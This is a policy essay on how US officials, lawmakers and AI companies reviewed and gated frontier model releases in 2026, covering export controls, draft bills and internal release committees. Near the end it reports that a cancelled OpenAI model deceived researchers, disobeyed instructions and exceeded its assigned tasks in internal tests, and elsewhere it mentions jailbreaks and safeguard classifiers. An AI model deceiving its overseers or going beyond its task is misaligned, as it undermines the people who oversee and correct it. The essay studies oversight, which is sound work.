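Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the Commerce Department wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), while Fable 5 stayed off the market. Allowing Mythos back first makes sense if officials were judging the users as well as the model, since Mythos went to a few known organisations and Fable was for anyone with an account.

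On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covers "deemed" exports, meaning access by foreigners inside the United States. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The company says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If they did find the old safeguards that strong,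 it is harder to see why the department had to withdraw the model.

Anthropic also made several promises:

- Before it broadly releases a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will let government partners test the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
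- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.

The company presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, not as conditions for getting Fable back. Even so, they somewhat resemble the mitigation agreements that CFIUS attaches to foreign purchases, except that no public document identifies who would enforce them. Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An order the president had signed four weeks earlier stated that it did not authorise such approval.

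### Why OpenAI held back GPT-5.6

The Information reported that on 24 June, while Fable was still off the market, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. The request came from the White House's cyber and science offices. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

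The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. Altman had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted by teiss).

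The review may not have been entirely voluntary. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the US government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI said it was complying because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, which suggests that it did not feel free to release the model immediately.

The government restricted GPT-5.6 before it had finished the tests that were supposed to identify dangerous models. According to Quartz, OpenAI and the administration regarded the model as about as capable as Mythos 5. But under OpenAI's rules, the largest version, Sol, did not reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The preview also included Terra and Luna, the two cheaper versions.

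CAISI tested the models while technical staff from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch all three publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the meetings and tests were voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

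### An unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, and said it had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

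The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The NSA has a key role. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework's text was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch.

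In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the framework can plan a launch around it, while a start-up that hasn't read it can't tell whether its next model would be covered.

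The order requires secrecy only for the tests. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to score below the threshold, and because they might reveal what US intelligence knows about attacking computer networks. Neither reason applies to the rest of the framework. A company could read how long a review lasts, who decides and how to contest a finding without learning anything that would help it cheat.

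### GPT-6 Astra and later models

In early August OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because its tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This time the company's own safety rules required it to hold the model back. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

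OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it "in the coming days", but only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6, as its first model to reach the Critical level, so one would expect the new framework to have applied to it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external attempts to break the model's safeguards, stricter isolation during development, and monitoring of how customers' copies behave. It doesn't mention a government review, though one could have taken place during the four weeks between the two announcements.

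The same problem affects everything released since. The US government doesn't disclose which models companies have submitted, how long it kept them or what officials found. Without figures like those China's internet regulator and the US antitrust agencies publish, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA examined every frontier model released between August and December 2026 or none of them.

### Export controls as blocking power

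The executive order gave nobody the authority to stop a release. The Commerce Department most likely drew that authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can notify a company through an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately and stays private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly. Because the government has not published the letter to Anthropic, lawyers have had to guess at its legal basis.

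Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the authority plausible on its face. He examined three things that Commerce might have been controlling.

The weights fit the law best, because a file of weights is technology that somebody can export. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some needed to fix the safeguards.

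The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer could therefore count as an export if it helped a foreigner build such a tool. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so to justify banning all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones.

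The ban seems to have covered access to the running model, although the government has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

A more sceptical essay in the Harvard Law Review noted that the answers in question did not exist yet, and that the bureau itself has said potential access to technology is not a release of it. Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the Biden-era rule that included the entry for model weights.

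No court has decided the question. Anthropic complied within hours, and the government lifted the control 18 days later. Unlike the antitrust agencies, Commerce needed only a letter to impose the control, and a company that sued would have had to keep its product off the market during the case.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the order's promise not to require licences doesn't mention export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may therefore help officials make the case for restricting it. Declining to volunteer doesn't protect a developer either, since the government restricted Fable before the framework existed.

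### Delay, thoroughness and evasion so far

| Release | What happened | Delay linked to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, general access | Withdrawn 12 June, back 1 July | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5, partners only | Withdrawn 12 June, cleared for some partners 26 June | At least 14 days |
| GPT-5.6, general access | Preview for about 20 companies 26 June, public launch 9 July | 13 days |
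| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announced a slowdown in early August, release began 3 September | None known |

Every known delay with a clear end lasted less than 30 days, whereas a merger that receives a second request often takes most of a year. However, officials had no deadline in either Anthropic's case or OpenAI's. Both companies could also send senior people to Washington for weeks, which a smaller developer might not manage. Anthropic's delay was probably more harmful per day than OpenAI's, because people had already begun to use Fable in their work, while OpenAI's customers still had the older models they were used to.

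The record on thoroughness is worse. US officials took part in testing Fable for weeks and did not stop the launch, then withdrew the model because of a private company's report. Either the tests missed a serious weakness, or officials overreacted to a small one. Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI also expects users to find new ones. If a reviewer withdrew a model whenever someone found a jailbreak, soon no model would pass, so the reviewer needs a way to judge how serious each jailbreak is.

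Anthropic has begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon report would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. The scale seems sensible, but the companies writing it sell the models it would be used to judge, so the government would need to check the scores itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, similarly argues against accepting AI's results out of trust in institutions.

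Evasion is hard to define when a review is voluntary, because a company that doesn't take part breaks no rule. The largest gap is the reported exemption for open-weight models. If the reports are right, the framework covers hosted models, which officials could still order a company to switch off, but not published weights, which nobody can recall. The administration may have exempted open-weight models to help American ones compete with Chinese ones. The framework doesn't cover the Chinese models at all, including Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says could reproduce Amazon's most serious result.

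### Is it a licence in disguise?

Critics from different political camps have said that the government is in effect licensing models. On 26 June a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, claimed to have predicted from the start that the order would become a licensing system in practice, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026). In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that the punishment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. It also warned of favouritism, since a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order the worst kind of licensing,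 because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

The administration answers that it faced a serious risk to the country's networks and that companies remain free to release what they like. The claim about risk deserves some weight, since even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

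The suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic is harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests the security concern was real. OpenAI was still treated more gently, because it received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch.

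Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this action met none of those standards. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the standards and the procedure. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. It mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

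Calling the review a licensing system overstates what the government has built, because no rule requires every developer to apply and Astra apparently reached the public without a visible approval. But "voluntary" poorly describes what happened in June. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its models, and it could not go ahead if the Commerce Department did not reply. OpenAI was under no such order but waited for a favourable signal anyway.

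An essay in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to set up a permit system without a legal basis. That may be true of a written rule, but OpenAI had received only a request and so had no order to challenge.

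## Bills and proposals for AI release review

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for review before release. The main proposals for such a law differ most in what a developer could do if the reviewer didn't respond.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed approval system in which a developer would need permission before training a large model and again before releasing it. Three proposals from the summer of 2026 would let developers release models without permission. Anthropic's framework (2026) would let an agency act against a developer for any of four listed violations. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give the NSA early access to models. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the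 Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

| Proposal | If the reviewer is silent | Review clock | Burden of proof | Blocking power | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | No release | Stages from before training until release | Developer must show the model is safe | Regulator | Continuing safety and security duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Release allowed | None before release | Agency must show a listed violation | Agency, or a court at its request | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on released ones |
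| Warner's July bill | Release allowed | 21 days of access | Nobody has to prove anything about safety | None if the developer gives access on time | Daily fines if it doesn't |
| FRONTIER Act | Release allowed | None before release | Secretary must find an imminent danger | Secretary of Commerce | The same emergency power, and fines |

Only *Certified Safe* amounts to premarket approval. Warner's bill requires a waiting period, as a notify-and-wait rule would, but gives the reviewer no power to object.

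### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

The idea of an "FDA for AI" predates these bills. Carpenter and Ezell quote the emeritus professor Gary Marcus, who asked Congress in 2023 for an FDA-like system to weigh the risks and benefits of large AI deployments. In May 2026, White House officials discussed vetting models in a similar way, but the June executive order ruled out licensing.

Carpenter and Ezell think approval would work badly for frontier AI if Congress simply copied it from drug law, partly because the product is hard to define. A molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or let customers fine-tune it. If every change needed approval, the agency would spend its time on trivial updates, but if none did, the approval would soon apply to a model nobody used. The FRONTIER Act handles this by requiring a new public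 report for a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights, and gives officials 180 days to write the detailed criteria.

Another reason is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people know too little about the possible outcomes to give them probabilities. Drug trials are large enough for ordinary statistics on known side effects, but those statistics are less reassuring for AI. If testers try *n* random requests and none produces a certain harm, they can be 95% confident that the harm occurs in fewer than about 3/*n* of requests. After a million clean tests, a billion real requests could still produce up to about 3,000 failures. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the tests, but attackers look for requests that the testers missed.

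AI can also harm people who have never used the model, such as through a cyberattack or an engineered disease, while most drugs harm only the people who take them. Some biological medicines carry a risk of infection too, but Carpenter and Ezell note that specialists know many of the warning signs.

Several companies may share responsibility for one AI product when one trains the model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds the app. Drug law makes a single sponsor responsible for the whole approval application, even if someone else discovered the drug, but AI has no equivalent yet.

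Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval. They want regulators to learn from lighter AI rules, such as required reports of test results, while researchers improve the tests. The FDA's methods developed similarly, since its system of trial phases owed much to work at the National Cancer Institute. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that approval usually exists alongside other kinds of regulation, so a country can have both an approval agency and the right to sue.

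### A certificate modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* proposes rules modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. They would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would first apply for a training authorisation, describing the model, the timetable, the abilities it expected at each stage and its security measures.

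During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a deployment card stating the legal conditions for its use, and the developer would have continuing safety duties.

This design partly avoids the problem of unknown harms, because the regulator chooses the tests while watching the model develop. The regulator still has to think of the right tests, which Salvador lists as one of five main difficulties. The others are designing reliable experiments, keeping the paperwork manageable, the risk that a threshold based on computing power covers the wrong models, and the risk that a developer might use a model without permission, for instance inside the company.

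The case for copying the FAA relies on American airlines' safety record. Salvador put the toll at two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would be tempted to do the same.

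### The arguments over an "FDA for AI"

The main objection to approval is that people would lose the benefits of the models it delayed. Critics usually cite the fall in new drugs after 1962, although the stricter default was only one of several possible causes. Delay could matter more in AI, because a model that waited ten months, the FDA's goal for reviewing a standard new drug, might be out of date by the time it was approved.

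Supporters can answer that a rule for frontier models would leave every older model on the market, so customers would have to wait only for the new model's improvements. If testing is the main cost of approval, as Carpenter and Ezell think, large AI developers already pay part of it, and the added cost depends on how many more tests the regulator demands and how long its queue gets. This reply is convincing if a review takes a few weeks, but not if it takes most of a year.

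Critics also expect approval to favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and testers. The usual remedy is a threshold that exempts smaller developers. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare small companies the cost of approval, but it would also exempt any cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

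*Certified Safe* counts the small number of frontier developers as an advantage, because the regulator would have few models to examine. Carpenter and Ezell similarly suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms. If they are right, a regulator might come to prefer the concentrated market that critics fear.

The third worry is political misuse. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because their profits depend on getting the next product approved. If AI companies depended on approval in the same way, a president would also have leverage over those that criticised the government. That leverage already exists without a licensing law. In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its treatment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration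 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, called that oversight unpredictable.

A law could reduce the danger by limiting the grounds for blocking a model and requiring written reasons that a court can review. The government published no such reasons for its export-control order against Fable 5. The objection is therefore strong against giving an agency broad discretion, but it also supports replacing the present arrangement with a narrow law.

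### Anthropic's framework and its four violations

Anthropic proposed its framework in June 2026, just before the government made it withdraw Fable 5. Amodei wrote that safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, and that these were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the executive order to go further and make testing mandatory.

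The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a system card (a summary of a model's abilities and test results) with each major release and a wider risk report at least every six months. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator to review the risk report and publish an opinion on it.

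The framework then offers lawmakers a choice of enforcement powers. In one version, an agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer hasn't published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

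The agency could fine the developer or stop it from releasing further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies, just as the US merger agencies must go to court to block a deal. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a provisional order, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

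These limits address much of the worry about political misuse, but a developer with a clean record could still release a dangerous model before any outsider had judged it. The system card comes out with the model, and the risk report that the evaluator reviewed may be months old. After release, the agency could still restrict a hosted model, but it could not recall published weights.

The evaluator's opinion would matter a lot, especially if the agency couldn't substitute its own. Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests paying them from a common fund. Without such measures, evaluators would depend on repeat business from the companies they judge.

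Like Anthropic's proposal, OpenAI's 2026 proposal includes an evaluator who could not block a release. Under Anthropic's proposal, however, an adverse finding would give the agency grounds to act.

### Warner's 21 days of access

Under Warner's bill, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI security centre access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The centre would get the weights and the software needed to run them. It could then offer security guidance, which the developer would not have to follow. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could also test the model against their own systems before its public release.

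The bill would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made up of officials and outside experts. The board would determine which abilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered by the bill, but it would not decide on individual releases.

After 21 days, the developer could release the model whether the NSA had said nothing or had found a serious problem, because the bill gives the agency no power to object. To stop the release, an agency would have to use another law, such as export controls. A later Warner proposal would give a safety board access 45 days before release. More time would help the testers, but developers could still release by default unless the law also required the board's consent.

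A developer that missed the deadline would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If it did not, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. The clause on fines is oddly drafted because it counts the days on which a model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". A slow answer from the NSA might therefore increase the fine for a developer that had already broken the access rule.

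Over a year, the minimum fine would come to $36.5 million, which a large developer could treat as a cost of doing business. Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill has a minimum ten times as high. The bill would make the Energy Department set up a mandatory testing programme for the most powerful models within 90 days, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The latest action listed is the bill's referral to a Senate committee in September 2025.

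### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act followed a broader House draft that Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. That draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

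The July bill also would not require developers to pass a review before release. They would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, but could do so on release day. Other duties increase with the developer's size. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

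The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the assessor would then judge whether the response was adequate. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

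The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, without a court's permission, and would normally cover modified versions of the model. It would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. A final order would need a written factual basis, but the Secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary grounds.

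This power is stronger than any in Warner's bill and better defined than the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. This bill might still not have helped Anthropic much. The company's main defence was that other AI models could reproduce the result that worried officials. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic would have needed to find the same information in a source such as a textbook or public website.

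The standard for routine assessments looks weak by comparison. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Under a literal reading, a model that brought $5 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a one-in-two chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. Commerce officials could set stricter minimum requirements and would probably need to.

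The assessments would also be slow to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the department licensed the first available assessor. A law passed in January 2027 might not produce a first assessment until the middle of 2028.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar took part in talks on a separate bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. On 14 September, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models. They also wanted a duty of care, which would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also override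 state AI laws.

Giving an agency the power to block an AI release doesn't determine whether a developer may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded. Congress could attach that power to an approval rule, a waiting period or an emergency order, and these would have very different effects on an agency with too few testers.

On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The coalition also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

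The coalition opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Anthropic's framework would similarly let federal law override state law only on specific subjects where the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's own proposals. This position could be a serious obstacle to a deal, because uniform national rules are one of the main benefits a federal law would offer AI companies.

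### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic's proposals became more ambitious in the autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. A draft bill from Anthropic became public in October. A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development.

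The plan would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

The wait would apply to the company's own use of a model, whereas Warner's 21 days apply only before a model goes on sale. Evaluators would have time to examine a new model before its work affected the design of its successor, since an undetected flaw could carry over. The wait could also slow development considerably. If a company built a new generation every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half of that time, although staff could continue their research with older models.

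Enforcing the plan would depend on evaluators embedded in the company, because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but not whether an engineer has asked it to improve training code. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing a series of smaller improvements.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had defended the government's action against Fable 5, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation would serve the industry's own interests. Anthropic would indeed find the rules easier to meet than a rival with less money would. But the plan would also slow Anthropic's own research, which makes it a poor way to gain an advantage.

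### Internal use and the state of the bills

Most of these proposals deal with internal use in some way, but few would let the government stop it.

| Proposal | Use inside the company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Needs permission, but hard to police | Policy proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Risk reports cover it; power to stop it unclear | Policy proposal |
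| Warner's July bill | Apparently not covered, since the duty begins before a model goes on the market | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered by assessments and emergency orders | Introduced |
| Amodei's November principles | 60 to 90 day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Outline for legislation |

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists Warner's July bill, S. 5061, as introduced. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any bills the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

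## Release committees inside AI companies

AI companies already decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release, and some have given a board or committee the power to stop a launch. Few companies state whether a launch can go ahead if that body says nothing, so outsiders have to infer the answer from who must act before a release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and it became a group of independent directors led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that executives would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release.

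That power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, and OpenAI made commitments to both so that they wouldn't. Under these commitments, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and Kolter can observe the company's board meetings but doesn't sit on that board.

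A power to halt a release is weaker than a requirement that the committee approve it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a staff group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Management then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. If neither the committee nor the board intervenes, the model is released. This is close to notify-and-wait, but the commitments set no minimum time between the briefing and the launch. If executives briefed the committee the evening before a launch, it could still order a halt but would have little time to find a reason to do so.

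Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until the company had dealt with a risk, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will drop a product over safety, but weaker evidence about the committee, because management could have made the same decision alone.

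### The joint board with Microsoft and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, also had a joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in 2023 that this board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, which on paper made it a form of premarket approval.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some small trials had mixed in answers from an early version. It said the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's history of OpenAI, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse from an employee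 who stopped one of them after a board meeting.

Microsoft staff gave the product to real users before the approval board had agreed, which would be evasion by the standards of drug law. They may have thought a small trial didn't count as deployment. An approval rule needs a definition of release that covers limited tests, and someone has to notice when a team ignores the rule. The board had no inspectors and depended on the two companies to tell it what they were doing.

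### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Company experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to deploy or develop models can go ahead. If they don't respond, the plans can't proceed, so this is an approval rule, but both reviewers are part of management.

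The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to elect some of the directors, normally hear about the decision only after the two officials have made it, so their silence has no effect. But both must explicitly approve the report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks.

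Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months rather than with each release, and adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, the separate analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Staff may therefore use such a model for weeks before the analysis appears.

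Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if it covers a model that has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The trust can also require a public or private outside review of all or part of any other report. A critical review can't block a release, though it could embarrass the company.

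Anthropic can also change its procedure quickly, whereas a drug company would have to persuade Congress to change the FDA's approval rule. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

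- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole system

The board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. These duties don't give it the power to approve, delay or stop a release. A committee could argue that it needs to stop the release of a flawed model because it can't ensure a fix once the model is public, but the company would have to agree. The outside evaluator can't block a release either, as is also the case in Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals for legislation.

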